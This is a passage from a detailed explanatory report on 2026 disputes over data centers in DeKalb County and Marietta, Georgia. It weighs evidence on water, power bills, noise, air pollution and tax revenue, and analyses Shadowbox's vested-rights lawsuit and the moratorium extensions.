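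### A city that sells electricity

Each new data center would be a large electricity customer for Marietta, because the city owns the BLW, the utility that would supply both disputed sites. This gave the council a reason to welcome data centers that did not apply in DeKalb County, which can tax a data center and sell it water but does not sell electricity.

Marietta buys most of its power through the Municipal Electric Authority of Georgia (MEAG Power), and Marietta Power resells it to homes and businesses. MEAG Power is a public agency that owns shares of power plants, including the nuclear plant Vogtle, on behalf of 49 communities. Under long-term contracts, the cities pay their share of the plants' costs even when they do not need all of the electricity. A new customer can help spread those fixed costs, as long as the city does not have to buy more power at a higher price.

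The city also transfers part of the utility's earnings to its general fund, which pays for services such as police and fire protection. More profitable power sales can therefore reduce pressure to raise property taxes. This can affect council members' judgment even if they gain nothing personally, because they have to balance the city's budget.

Marietta's gain would depend on the price of the electricity. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the city would collect about $11 million a year from Prime's data center at full power, which fits Clay's promise of "millions." But most of that could go toward the cost of the power. A reader who claimed to have attended every meeting on Bells Ferry commented on East Cobb News that any data center there would have to pay the market rate plus 3%. At that rate, Prime's project would earn the utility only about $330,000 a year. The benefit would be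 larger if, as Clay implied, Marietta was already paying for power it could not otherwise sell at a good price.

Bells Ferry was worth more to the utility because even the reduced 60 MW version would have used more than three times as much electricity as Prime's project. Marietta Power said that a data center there would not strain the grid or affect current customers, which the city attributed to the "careful structure" of any future contract. No contract had been signed, so residents could not check either assurance.

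City ownership also made the council more accountable for electricity bills. The Public Service Commission does not set Marietta Power's rates, so if a data center raised costs for other customers, residents could blame their own city government. DeKalb's commissioners, by contrast, could tell worried residents that the state was responsible for power rates. Marietta's council also had more power than DeKalb's Board to protect residents from higher bills, because the city could set the price and terms before it agreed to supply a data center.

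## Evidence on the reasons given: water, power bills, noise, air and tax revenue

Residents of DeKalb County and Marietta raised nearly the same objections to data centers, but the projects they faced differed greatly in size. Prime's conversion on Powers Ferry Place would use up to 18 MW. The campus near Ellenwood would have about 1 million square feet, and its floor area is the best guide to its power demand. DeKalb's planners assumed 12 MW for 80,000 square feet, and at that rate the campus would need about 150 MW. At the power density planned for Bells Ferry in Marietta, the campus would need about 310 MW.

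### Water

Metro Atlanta has less water to spare than most large urban areas. It lies at the headwaters of six small river systems, and granite bedrock limits its access to groundwater, according to the Metropolitan North Georgia Water Planning District's *Why Water Planning for Data Centers Matters*. Georgia was also in a drought in 2026.

The cooling system largely determines how much water a data center uses. Evaporative systems can lose 80% of their water to the air, so little of it returns to the rivers. *Data Center Development from a Water Perspective* (Johnson and Benoit, 2026) reported that developers in metro Atlanta had requested as much as 9 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling. Requests for closed-loop cooling typically ranged from 5,000 to 50,000 gallons a day, enough for 50 to 500 people at the paper's estimate of 100 gallons per person a day.

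Those numbers are requested amounts rather than metered use, and the projects varied in size. Project Sail, a data center proposed in Coweta County, would need 910 MW of power and lose 4 million gallons of water a day, according to Manganiello (2026), water policy director of the environmental group Chattahoochee Riverkeeper. That is about 4,400 gallons a day per megawatt. The table applies this rate to the two disputed projects.

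| Project | Evaporative cooling, gallons lost per day | Closed-loop cooling, gallons requested per day |
|---|---|---|
| 18 MW conversion | About 79,000 | Probably near the low end of 5,000 to 50,000 |
| 1-million-square-foot campus (150 to 310 MW) | About 660,000 to 1.4 million | Probably near the high end of 5,000 to 50,000 |

Both developers promised closed-loop cooling. If they kept that promise, water would be a weak reason to refuse either project. The Ellenwood land is zoned for 267 homes, which would use about 67,000 gallons a day with 2.5 people in each. A closed-loop campus could use less. Atlanta Community Press Collective reported that Prime's representatives told the Marietta council the cooling water would never touch the city's plumbing. That was probably a slight exaggeration, because operators occasionally have to flush and refill a closed loop.

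The best-known local warning came from Cole Blackwell, general manager of the Cobb County–Marietta Water Authority, which supplies Marietta. Blackwell said that some data centers "may use over one million gallons of water per day" and that he had heard of some using three million, according to WSB Radio's *Water providers warn data center growth could strain metro Atlanta's water supply*. He did not name a facility or cite a measurement. His first figure is plausible for a large site. At Project Sail's rate, a data center with evaporative cooling would lose a million gallons a day at about 230 MW. The Ellenwood campus could reach that size, but Prime's project would be much too small.

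Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told WSB-TV that much of the water a data center takes in goes back to the water system. That can be true of some designs, but not of an evaporative system that loses 80% of its water. Recycled water is a better argument for the coalition, since Google can use it for all the cooling at its Douglas County site. Other industries also use a lot of water. Bartow County's administrator, Peter Olsen, told GPB that a solar panel factory and a battery plant in the county were taking 5 million gallons a day.

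Closed-loop cooling saves water but needs more electricity, a trade-off that Blackwell also described to WSB Radio. Generating that electricity uses water too, which offsets some of the saving. Plant McDonough, a gas plant in Cobb County, loses about 3,000 gallons a day for each megawatt of capacity, according to Manganiello's figures. If closed-loop cooling raised the power demand of an 18 MW data center by a fifth, a similar plant would lose about 11,000 more gallons a day, but the data center would save several times as much. The main drawbacks of closed-loop cooling are therefore its higher price, electricity use and fan noise.

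Local governments can require closed-loop cooling or bargain over water before they approve a project. One community negotiated a data center's withdrawals down to 300,000 gallons a day, according to *Senator Warnock to EPA Administrator Zeldin on Data Centers* (Warnock, 2026). Johnson and Benoit noted that developers had scaled back many requests for several million gallons.

But a county also has to meter the water use it has approved. Residents of a subdivision in Fayetteville, south of Atlanta, complained of low water pressure in 2025. *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water* (Skibell, 2026) reported that the county utility then found that a nearby data center had taken nearly 30 million gallons without initially paying. County officials at first accused the operator, QTS, of using unauthorized lines and owing $147,000, according to *Data Center in Fayetteville investigated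 for water usage* (Atlanta Tribune, 2026). Spread over a year, 30 million gallons is about 82,000 gallons a day, far less than the figures in Blackwell's warning, but the county did not notice it until residents complained.

### Power bills

When Georgia Power builds a plant, its customers pay the cost, plus a profit, over several decades. The Public Service Commission (PSC) decides how much households, businesses and industry each pay. Households were responsible for roughly half of power plant costs in the company's last full rate case, in 2022, according to Shober's analysis for the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group (*Will the New OpenAI Data Center Raise Georgia Power Bills?*).

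Shober used OpenAI's planned 3,200 MW data center near Savannah to show how growth can help or hurt households. Peak demand in the 2022 case was about 16,000 MW. Adding the data center would raise it to 19,200 MW and cut households' share of plant costs from about 50% to 42%. But the total cost would rise, and Shober wrote that new plants cost twice as much as older ones.

Suppose the existing plants cost $100 a year, of which households pay $50, and a new data center raises demand by 20%. If new capacity cost the same as old, the total would be $120 and households would still pay $50. If it cost twice as much, the total would be $140 and households would pay about $58, an increase of 17%. Households would avoid that increase only if the data center paid more than its ordinary share. Their bills therefore depend heavily on the terms of the data center's contract, which the public can't see.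 Georgia Power's contract with OpenAI was entirely redacted, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power's regulator for the first time* (2026).

#### What the PSC's rules require

The PSC's billing rules, adopted in early 2025, apply to new customers expected to need at least 100 MW. Georgia Power (2024) wrote the threshold to cover all premises on the same or adjoining land, so a developer cannot avoid the rules by dividing one site into smaller accounts. The company can demand financial security in case a customer fails to pay. These customers pay upfront for equipment that serves only their site, but pay for power plants through their bills.

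Each month, the customer pays the regular rate or a minimum bill, whichever is higher. The minimum is meant to cover the power plants and transmission lines built to serve that customer. A data center that opened late or used less power than planned would still owe the minimum. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order on Georgia Power Company's Revision to Rules and Regulations* explains that the PSC can raise the regular rates later but cannot change the minimum in a signed contract.

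PSC staff called this approach reasonable in concept, but they could not tell whether the minimum amounts would be high enough because Georgia Power had given them a framework for setting the minimum without a calculation they could repeat. Staff have 30 days to object to each contract. If they don't object, or if they do and the commissioners take no action for another 30 days, the contract takes effect without a vote.

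Accounts differ on what a data center owes if it leaves early. Under the draft terms described in the PSC's April 2025 order, it would owe minimum bills for the rest of the contract. Shober wrote that it "was later revealed" that customers owe only two years' worth. A company that left five years into a 15-year contract would therefore owe ten years of minimum bills under the draft terms, but only two by Shober's account. Even a full 15-year contract covers less than half the time needed to pay off a new gas plant.

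According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Analysts warn Georgia Power bills will rise* (2025), PSC staff testified in November 2025 that Georgia Power had signed most of its data center contracts before the rules took effect. The staff also warned that the planned power plants could add $20 or more to a household's monthly bill.

#### What households were promised

The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulation and Granting Certification of Capacity* sets out a December 2025 settlement in which Georgia Power guaranteed at least $8.50 a month of "downward pressure" on household rates from 2029 through 2031, even if the data centers never arrive. WGAU's *Georgia Power says OpenAI deal could save customers about $15 a month* (2026) reported that the company raised its projection to $15 a month after the commission approved the OpenAI contract in August 2026.

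Downward pressure on rates may not lower bills. Georgia Power promised to propose rates $8.50 lower "than they otherwise would have been", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power CEO teases plans to lower rates, touts data center expansion* (2026). If other costs added $20, the bill would still rise by $11.50. Liz Coyle of the consumer group Georgia Watch said bills might just be "not going up as fast", in an Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2025). A typical household was then paying more than $175 a month.

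Nobody can check such a promise from a bill, because it depends on an estimate of what rates would otherwise have been. Georgia Power had made a similar promise of $2.89 a month for 2026 through 2028. Shober cited testimony that the company never produced verifiable evidence that it kept that promise. In *Lame duck commission sides with Georgia Power and data centers*, the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy also objected that the model behind the $8.50 assigned new large customers only part of the cost of the new plants.

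Kim Greene, then Georgia Power's chief executive, summed up the company's case as "They pay more, so you pay less." Greene (2026), in *Data centers raise electric prices and lower reliability, but not in Georgia*, pointed to a May 2026 rate cut that would save a typical household about $50 a year. But *Georgia Power Rates Dip, But the Savings Aren't Likely to Last*, from Inside Climate News, attributes the cut largely to cheaper fuel, so the cut is poor evidence that data centers reduce bills. Swartz reported that the six rate increases that had angered voters added about $43 a month. These are equally poor evidence that data centers raise bills, because one of the largest paid for new reactors at Plant Vogtle that Georgia Power had planned long before the data center boom.

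#### The dispute over fuel

The PSC froze base rates through 2028, but Georgia Power recovers fuel costs separately. Bob Sherrier, a lawyer for two nonprofit groups, argued in May 2026 that households were already "subsidizing data centers' fuel costs." He said that data centers paid for their own fuel but that other customers were paying for new gas pipelines and for hedging, which protects against swings in fuel prices. Steven Hewitson, a lawyer for Georgia Power, disagreed, saying large customers would bring "massive benefits" to base rates, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *PSC signs off on lower bills for Georgia Power customers* (2026).

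*Data center expansion in Georgia has implications for consumers' power bills* (Durand, 2026) makes a similar complaint about fuel costs for the new gas units at Plants Bowen and Wansley. Durand, who founded a consumer group, writes that households began paying those costs on June 1.

Sherrier and Hewitson could both be right, since a data center might add to fuel charges while reducing base rates. The PSC agreed to hold a separate hearing on how it credits revenue from large customers' hourly pricing plan against fuel costs. The hearing was to end by December 2026, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Bigger Savings for Ratepayers* (2026).

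Neither local pause could do much about these costs. Prime's 18 MW data center is below the PSC's 100 MW threshold, and Marietta's own utility would supply it, so household bills there would depend on the contract the city negotiated. The Ellenwood campus would probably exceed the threshold and fall under the PSC's rules if Georgia Power served it. But Georgia Power spreads plant costs across its customers statewide, so a DeKalb household would face much the same risk from a campus near Savannah as from one in the county.

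### Noise

Decibels measure sound on a scale where each increase of 10 means ten times as much sound energy. In the open, sound from a small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles:

level at distance *d* = level at 50 feet − 20 × log₁₀(*d* ÷ 50)

A cooling unit that produces 70 decibels at 50 feet would therefore produce 50 at 500 feet. Ten identical units are only 10 decibels louder than one. The table gives the level for ten units as if they all stood in the same place.

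| Distance | One unit | Ten units |
|---|---|---|
| 50 feet | 70 dB | 80 dB |
| 300 feet | 54.4 dB | 64.4 dB |
| 500 feet | 50 dB | 60 dB |
| 750 feet | 46.5 dB | 56.5 dB |
| 1,000 feet | 44 dB | 54 dB |

DeKalb's rejected rules would have limited noise at the property line to 55 decibels at night. One unit would meet that limit at 300 feet, but ten would exceed it even at 750 feet, so a campus developer would need quieter equipment or sound barriers as well as distance. Widening the buffer from 500 to 750 feet would lower the noise by only 3.5 decibels, which many people would barely notice. Widening it from 500 feet to the 1,000 feet that some commissioners wanted would lower the noise by 6 decibels.

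If the county enforced the noise limit at the property line, the limit would protect homes regardless of the buffer. A buffer is useful mainly because it doesn't depend on inspections. The November draft (DeKalb County, 2025) also required a noise study, but developers had to propose remedies only if the noise exceeded 60 decibels, which was 5 decibels above the draft's own nighttime limit.

Prime's project was much smaller than the campus but closer to its neighbors. At 100 feet, the same cooling unit would produce 64 decibels, 14 more than the nighttime limit Prime had accepted. A wall like the one in DeKalb's draft would reduce the noise by 5 to 10 decibels, so Prime would also need quieter fans or more distance. Traffic on Interstate 75 might mask some of the sound, but less of it late at night. Measurements at the data center already operating at 1130 Powers Ferry Place would be a better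 guide than this formula.

The formula leaves out reflections from walls, absorption by the ground, and weather that bends sound back down. It also assumes a compact source. Near a long row of fans, sound falls by closer to 3 decibels per doubling of distance, so a campus may be louder at 500 feet than the table's estimate.

The most important omission for neighbors is low-frequency hum, which passes easily through walls and counts for little under A-weighted limits. A 75-decibel hum at 63 hertz, about the pitch of a low note on a bass guitar, measures only 49 decibels on an A-weighted meter, just within Prime's nighttime limit of 50. On a C-weighted meter it measures about 74, within Marietta's nighttime limit of 79. People would hear this hum clearly even though it meets both limits. Residents who fear a constant drone therefore have a reasonable objection even if a developer complies with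 every limit.

### Air pollution

Operators typically run each backup generator for an hour or less a month to test it, and also during blackouts, which may add a few hours a year. The generators' diesel exhaust contains fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone.

Federal rules hold emergency generators to looser pollution standards than engines that run regularly, but limit their use for testing and maintenance to 100 hours a year. Operators may run them without limit during emergencies. Georgia's Environmental Protection Division issues the air permits, which commonly cap yearly hours, fuel or emissions for large groups of generators to keep the site below the threshold for stricter federal rules.

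DeKalb's draft allowed ten hours of generator testing a month, or 120 hours a year, slightly more than the federal limit for emergency generators. The draft's Tier 4 requirement would have mattered more, since it cuts soot and nitrogen oxides by about 90%, according to Johnson and Benoit.

By a rough calculation, generators supplying 18 MW at full load for 100 hours would emit up to 11.5 metric tons of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel under the older Tier 2 standard. Tier 4 generators would emit about 1.2 metric tons of nitrogen oxides. For a campus of 150 to 310 MW, the totals would be about 96 to 198 metric tons under Tier 2 and 10 to 21 under Tier 4. Emissions from testing alone should be much lower, because few operators need 100 hours. They would rise if a utility paid data centers to switch to generators when demand is high, often on hot afternoons when ozone is already a problem.

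Research has shown that diesel exhaust can cause lung cancer and that fine particles worsen heart and lung disease. It's harder to show how much harm one data center does. Researchers usually estimate this by calculating the center's emissions, modeling how they spread and applying known rates of illness to the people exposed. The results depend heavily on how long the researchers assume its diesel generators run.

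The health study that Ted Terry wanted in DeKalb could have measured existing pollution near Ellenwood and modeled how much a campus would add. It probably couldn't have detected extra illness after the campus opened, because a few thousand neighbors are too few to reveal a small change. It also couldn't have determined whether the Marietta project would affect the breathing of Chris Conley's daughter. But it could have shown whether living 500 feet from a bank of generators was far enough away. The proposed $15,000 might have paid for a review of existing studies and some simple modeling, but not for a year of air monitoring.

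A small conversion with modern generators would probably add little pollution except very close to the exhaust. A campus with dozens of older engines is a more serious concern, particularly in a long blackout. Most of the pollution from either project's electricity would come from power plants elsewhere. The capacity that regulators approved in December 2025 would add an estimated 20 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Inside Climate News.

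### Tax revenue and jobs

A data center can pay a lot of property tax while needing few local services, since it sends no children to school and adds few cars to the roads. Bartow County, which welcomes data centers, expects $36 million in tax revenue from investments of $20 billion to $30 billion, Olsen told GPB. Even if that is a yearly figure, it is less than $2 for every $1,000 invested. Full property tax in Georgia would usually be around $10 or more per $1,000, so the estimate probably reflects tax breaks or covers only part of the investment.

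Servers also lose value quickly. If a company in DeKalb bought $100 million of them, it would pay $1.6 million in property tax in the first year, since Georgia taxes property on 40% of its value, and assuming a local rate of 4%. If the servers lost a fifth of their original value each year, the company would pay about $4.8 million over five years. The state's sales tax exemption would save the company $8 million on the purchase, $4 million of it in local taxes. In Marietta, where local sales taxes are lower, the local share would be $2 million.

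Those savings are a loss to the public only if the company would have come without the exemption. The state's auditors estimated that 70% of data centers would have. DeKalb would still be better off than if the land stayed vacant, because it would collect the property tax, plus tax on the building. A development authority could reduce that gain by granting its own property tax break.

The evidence on permanent jobs is less favorable. The developer of Bells Ferry expected about 40 employees in 347,200 square feet. At the same ratio, the Ellenwood campus would employ about 115 people and Prime's conversion about five. GPB reported that Chris Dockery, chair of Lumpkin County's commission, gave the small number of jobs as one reason data centers "aren't a good fit" there. Construction employs many more people, but only for a few years.

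Statewide, the exemption cost about $289,000 in fiscal year 2025 for each data center operating job that the auditors credited to it, or about $47,000 per job if construction jobs are included. Neither DeKalb nor Marietta can change that exemption, but each can decide whether to add a local tax break. Prime's project would bring perhaps five jobs, so the financial case for it depends almost entirely on property tax and the city's profit from selling power.

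## Lawsuits, expiry and renewal, August to December 2026

During one week in August 2026, a developer sued DeKalb County over its pause, and Marietta's council approved the data center that the city's pause had exempted. By November, Marietta had extended its pause for a year after considering whether to end it.

### The $30 million suit against DeKalb

Shadowbox Studios, the film company with about 155 acres of industrial land in south DeKalb, sued the county for $30 million on August 7. The company claims the county told it for three years that it could build a data center on International Park Drive, then adopted the moratorium after the company had spent millions on the property, according to WSB-TV's *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium* (2026). The evidence in the complaint includes an email in which the planning department told Shadowbox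 that the use "would be granted by right" in the county's industrial districts.

Nicole Massiah, whose commission district includes the site, had suspected for months that county officials were making written promises to developers, and she expected a court to hear the case "if not settled beforehand." The Board of Commissioners never approved those promises, which will probably be central to the county's defense. Georgia gives defendants 30 days after service to answer a complaint, so the county's answer was due around September. The suit was probably still pending in early December, because contested zoning cases usually take much longer than four months.

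A second company had a similar complaint but had not sued. WSB-TV reported on August 11 that both companies had spent millions preparing land in Massiah's district after planners assured them that they could build. The report did not name the second company. It placed Shadowbox's land off Bouldercrest Road, but that site may belong to the second company, because planners had written letters in 2024 about two sites, one on Bouldercrest Road and one on International Park Drive.

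Shadowbox was also appealing to the county's Zoning Board of Appeals, which scheduled a hearing for September 9. Such a board decides whether staff applied the zoning code correctly, but it cannot award damages or repeal a moratorium. On September 10, 95.5 WSB's *Plans for massive metro Atlanta data center hit another roadblock* (2026) reported a setback for the project, which it described as a data center of more than 1 million square feet. Given the timing, the appeal was probably either denied or delayed.

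### How a right to build vests in Georgia

A county can normally change the zoning rules after a landowner buys land, and the owner must follow the new ones. The vested-rights doctrine makes an exception for an owner that has committed itself so far under the old rules that applying the new ones would be unfair.

In the leading case, *Barker v. County of Forsyth* (1981), the Georgia Supreme Court held that an owner gains a vested right if it substantially changes its position by spending money because it will probably get a building permit. That expectation must rest on the existing zoning ordinance and on assurances from zoning officials. An owner that meets the test is entitled to the permit even if the government has since prohibited the use.

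This rule favors owners more than the rule in many other states, where an owner generally needs a valid permit and must have started substantial construction. In Georgia, assurances and spending can be enough. In *WMM Properties v. Cobb County* (1986), the court listed what an owner could rely on:

- permits that the government has already issued;
- the law in force when the owner files a proper application;
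- development plans that officials have approved, formally or informally;
- official assurances that a building permit will probably issue.

In *Recycle & Recover v. Georgia Board of Natural Resources* (1996), the court confirmed that an applicant has a right to a decision under the law in force on the filing date.

The doctrine does not protect an owner that relied on an official's mistake about what the law allowed. In *Corey Outdoor Advertising v. Board of Zoning Adjustments of Atlanta* (1985), the court held that a permit issued in violation of the zoning ordinance creates no vested right. Under a state statute that applies the same principle more broadly, an officer cannot bind the public by using a power the officer does not have, and everyone who deals with the government is responsible for knowing the limits of an officer's authority.

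### Whether Shadowbox meets the test

Shadowbox's best evidence is that planners told it three times between June 2023 and February 2025 that its industrial zoning allowed a data center, the last time in a formal letter. Few owners who rely on such assurances have them so clearly documented.

It is harder to say whether the zoning code allowed the project at all. WSB-TV described the land as "not zoned for data centers," and if a court agreed, the planners' letters could not create a right that the code denied. But the code neither listed nor prohibited data centers, and planners routinely have to match an unlisted use to a listed one. Georgia courts also tend to read unclear zoning language in the owner's favor.

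In a November 2025 report recommending new rules, county staff warned that without them data centers "could locate in areas where they may be incompatible" with their surroundings (DeKalb County, 2025). This could help Shadowbox, because the warning makes little sense unless the existing code allowed data centers somewhere. The county could answer that staff were describing a risk without conceding a right.

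The letters have weaknesses too. The April 2024 letter said that the classification depended on the details of the data center, and the county's 2024 letters on the two sites were non-binding. A letter saying that a zoning district allows a use is also not a promise to approve a particular building, which needs a site plan, grading permits and a review of stormwater and fire safety. Shadowbox would argue that *Barker* requires only that a permit was probable, and that officials have little discretion to refuse a permit for a use allowed by right.

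Shadowbox must also show that it spent the money because of the assurances. Only some of its spending is likely to count:

| Spending | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Buying land before June 2023 | Does not count, because the planners had not yet given an assurance |
| Preparing the site for a film studio | Counts only if the company would not have done it without the data center |
| Data center design, studies and utility work, June 2023 to July 8, 2025 | Strongest claim |
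| Work after the freeze began on July 8, 2025 | Weak claim, because the company knew the county had stopped accepting applications |

The developers told WSB-TV they had spent three years preparing their land. By August 2026 the freeze had been in force for 13 months of that time, so more than a third of the work may have come too late to count. Shadowbox had asked Georgia Power for 651 MW in March 2024, which shows it was serious about the data center before the freeze. But a request for power costs little compared with engineering work or a deposit, so the court would need to see how much Shadowbox then spent.

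The county could also argue that Shadowbox should have expected the rules to change, because planners had been considering a text amendment on data centers since 2023. If Shadowbox knew this, it took a risk by continuing to spend without filing. If it had filed a complete application in June 2025, before the freeze, it could have relied on the filing date as well as the planners' assurances.

On these facts Shadowbox has a serious but uncertain claim. Its case depends mostly on whether the planners' reading of the code was reasonable and how much the company spent on the data center before July 2025. A court would have to decide both from evidence.

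### A permit or money

The usual remedy for a vested right is a court order requiring the county to process the application under the old rules, or to issue the permit if the owner has met every requirement. Damages are harder to get. Georgia's constitution protects counties from most damages suits unless the legislature has waived that protection, and an amendment voters approved in 2020 lets people sue over unlawful government acts, but not for damages. A claim that planners misled the company could therefore fail even if a judge believed it.

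A takings claim avoids much of this problem, because both the state and federal constitutions require compensation when a government takes private property. But a takings claim over a temporary freeze is hard to win. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month stop on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Courts must weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. The justices added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism."

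DeKalb's freeze passed one year in July 2026, a month before Shadowbox sued. The Board had also rejected its draft rules in June, which made it harder to justify the delay as time to write rules. In the county's favor, Shadowbox could still use the land for other purposes, including the film studio it had planned, so the freeze did not make the property worthless. The planners' letters may help the company more here than in a claim for misrepresentation, because they are evidence of what it reasonably expected.

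The permit is also worth far more than the damages. Data centers commonly cost at least $10 million per megawatt to build, not counting servers, so a 651 MW campus would cost more than $6 billion. A $30 million judgment would be under half a percent of that. Shadowbox may therefore be suing partly to press for a settlement that lets it build. That would be politically difficult for the Board, since residents opposed to data centers were still filling its meetings in August.

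### The Ellenwood application

At the Board's meeting on August 11, residents in "No Data Campus" shirts asked for a fully funded, independent study of health and environmental effects before the county considered any more rules. WSB-TV reported that commissioners did not discuss data centers that day. Two days later, the campus proposed near Ellenwood was the first case on the Board's zoning agenda.

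The agenda, DeKalb County's *Board of Commissioners* (2026), lists PCC-DeKalb's application for a special land use permit (SLUP) to allow "utility structures" at two addresses on Loveless Place and one on Pineview Trail. It never uses the words "data center." The Board had already postponed the case three times, and the Planning Commission had twice recommended denial.

It is unclear whether the Board decided the case on August 13. The December 2025 draft resolution (DeKalb County, 2025) would have barred officials from granting or denying SLUPs for new data centers during the freeze. If the June extension kept that language, the Board had a reason to postpone the case again. But the county had sent the application back through the Planning Commission in July, which suggests some officials thought the Board could rule on it.

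PCC-DeKalb applied in June 2025, before the freeze, so it could argue that the county must judge its project under the code in force then. Even if that argument succeeded, the company would have no right to approval, because that code required a Board vote and the planners had concluded that the campus was a kind of storage that the overlay district prohibits. Shadowbox had favorable letters and land where planners thought it needed no Board vote, but it had not applied in time.

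The August agenda also included requests to rezone industrial land on Henrico Road, in the same overlay district as the Ellenwood site, for residential use. A developer wanted to build single-family homes on three of the lots, and the county's planning director sought the same zoning for two nearby addresses. The agenda does not connect these requests to data centers. Approving them, however, would have removed some of the industrial land where planners had said the code allowed data centers by right, and the change would not have expired as a moratorium does. The Planning Commission recommended denying the developer's request and postponing the director's requests for three zoning cycles.

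### DeKalb's freeze after September 30

It is uncertain whether DeKalb's freeze continued past September 30. Under the county's draft resolutions, the moratorium would end automatically at 11:59 p.m. on its last day unless the Board shortened or extended it. Keeping the freeze therefore required another vote.

The county was unlikely to adopt new rules before the deadline. The August 13 zoning agenda contained three text amendments, on residential entertainment, nuisance properties and the Hidden Hills neighborhood, but none on data centers.

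That left either an extension or a lapse of DeKalb's pause. On November 12, 95.5 WSB's *As Georgia communities restrict data centers, one city considers lifting its ban* (2026) named DeKalb, Cobb and Cherokee counties among the places that "have implemented" pauses. This is weak evidence of an extension. Cobb's pause was still in force, but the phrase could also describe one that had ended.

An extension is more likely than a lapse. The Board had already extended the freeze three times, each time before it expired, and had voted unanimously in December. A lapse would have let Shadowbox file for its campus under the 2015 code during its lawsuit, and as the planners read the code, the project would not have needed a hearing. No commissioner who spoke at length about data centers had wanted that result. Even Bolton, who opposed a ban and a year-long study, had defended the freeze.

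Another extension would have been legally risky, however. By October the freeze would have been nearly 15 months old, and a lawyer for Shadowbox could have argued that each renewal without a new draft was evidence that the county was using a temporary order as a ban.

If the freeze did lapse, the department could still have changed the interpretation in the planners' old letters and required a SLUP, or the Board could have adopted a new moratorium as soon as someone applied. A developer that filed before either step would have had a stronger case than Shadowbox had in August, because it could have relied on its filing date.

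### The election in District 3

The November 2026 election was likely to change who represents the area where most of the disputed projects are, but new DeKalb commissioners take office in January, too late to vote on the freeze that fall. The Democratic nominee for Massiah's District 3 seat was Keyanna Jones Moore, an environmental policy consultant who spoke against data centers at the June 23 meeting, Williams reported. DeKalb votes overwhelmingly Democratic, so Democratic nominees are strong favorites in countywide and district races.

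Replacing Massiah with Moore would probably strengthen the opposition without giving it control of the Board. Massiah said she wanted no data centers in her district's "backyards," but she also argued that the code needed to define and regulate them, whereas Moore had opposed data centers themselves. The change might not affect the length of the freeze. Massiah apparently supported the twelve-month extension that failed 3 to 4 in December 2025, so the count would stay the same with Moore in her seat unless another commissioner changed sides.

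### Marietta approves the Powers Ferry project

Marietta's council voted 5 to 2 on August 12 to approve Prime Storage's data center on Powers Ferry Place, five weeks after postponing the decision. Opponents had planned a rally before the meeting, according to Dillon's *Marietta council approves data center despite six-month moratorium* (2026). The moratorium did not block the approval because the council had exempted Prime's application when it adopted the pause in July. The activist Taylor Arnold had predicted that the council would wait a month and then approve the project.

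Some residents at the meeting supported the data center and said it would bring jobs. Others feared its effects on the environment and the neighborhood, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta city council members receive threats after approving controversial data center* (2026). The jobs argument was weak, since the finished data center would probably employ only about five people.

Prime planned to convert only part of an existing storage building on a property of about 11 acres and put some equipment outside. News reports described an "11-acre data center," which makes the project seem much larger than it is. The difference matters when comparing it with the campuses that residents elsewhere in metro Atlanta were fighting, though a neighbor could still worry about noise from the outdoor equipment.

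Within days, people were posting threats against city leaders on social media. The city said on August 18 that it was monitoring the comments closely.

The approval left Prime in a much stronger legal position than either developer in DeKalb. The elected council had voted in its favor, with conditions the company could plan around, so Prime did not need to rely on a planner's reading of an old code. If Prime then spent heavily on the conversion, *Barker* would make it hard for a later council to revoke the right to build. The opponents' main remaining options were to sue over the approval or make sure the city enforced the conditions.

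### The proposal to end Marietta's pause

In November, with seven weeks left on the moratorium, Marietta's council considered ending it and adopting permanent rules. The proposal would have limited data centers to heavily industrial parts of the city and required a special land use permit for each one, 95.5 WSB reported on November 12.

Mayor Steve Tumlin presented it as a way to define data centers "so we can move on." Developers would have had to prove to the council that a project would not endanger nearby homes or hotels. Tumlin said this would keep data centers away from schools and churches, and that the council's discretion would probably make approval harder.

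The proposal was stricter than the rules the council had applied when it approved Prime's project three months earlier. Prime's land is zoned for retail and lies beside apartments and a hotel, so the same application would almost certainly have failed the new location test. Bells Ferry might have failed it too, because the council had rezoned that land only to light industrial. Both projects could have argued that their earlier approvals protected them.

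Chuck Clay, a former state senator and Prime's lawyer, did not object to tighter rules. He hoped the proposal would "alleviate fears, whether grounded or ungrounded," and repeated that the data center would not affect the water supply. He also said the city would benefit from "selling power at the highest rate they can," but did not say how much it would keep after paying for the power. Prime had little to lose from the proposal because it already had its approval, and strict rules could keep competitors out of a city with limited electricity to sell.

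The proposal was less attractive to residents who wanted no more data centers than the mayor may have thought. Companies could not apply during a moratorium, but under the proposal they could apply as soon as the pause ended, and five council members had just shown that they would approve a project over strong opposition. Opponents of data centers in DeKalb had faced the same choice in June, when they urged their commissioners to reject rules that would have required a Board vote on large projects.

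### The extension through 2027

On November 12, Marietta's council dropped the plan to end the moratorium and voted unanimously to extend it. The new term directly follows the first and runs from January 1 through December 31, 2027, according to 95.5 WSB's *Marietta City Council unanimously extends data center moratorium through 2027* (2026). WSB-TV reported that the council tabled the zoning amendment, so it can return to the same text later.

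Council members said they wanted more time to gather information and hear from the public. In their reported remarks, they did not commit to a study of noise, water or power. The city had produced a proposal since July with a location rule and a permit requirement, so a lack of rules to consider cannot fully explain another year's delay. Public distrust was probably a bigger reason. "It's also an issue of public trust," one member said, adding that people get angry when they feel unrepresented, whether or not a decision is good for them.

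Residents thanked the council for the extension but criticized its handling of the matter, asking for more transparency and more say before the city wrote its proposals. One told the members that "the people shouldn't be having to ask you; you should be asking them." Residents had made a similar complaint about the Bells Ferry rezoning in June, and the city had replied that it gave public notice. Both accounts can be true, because many neighbors miss newspaper advertisements and signs on the property.

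Nine days before the vote, Georgia voters had elected a governor who campaigned on a statewide moratorium and had given Democrats a majority on the Public Service Commission. No council member cited those results in the reported remarks.

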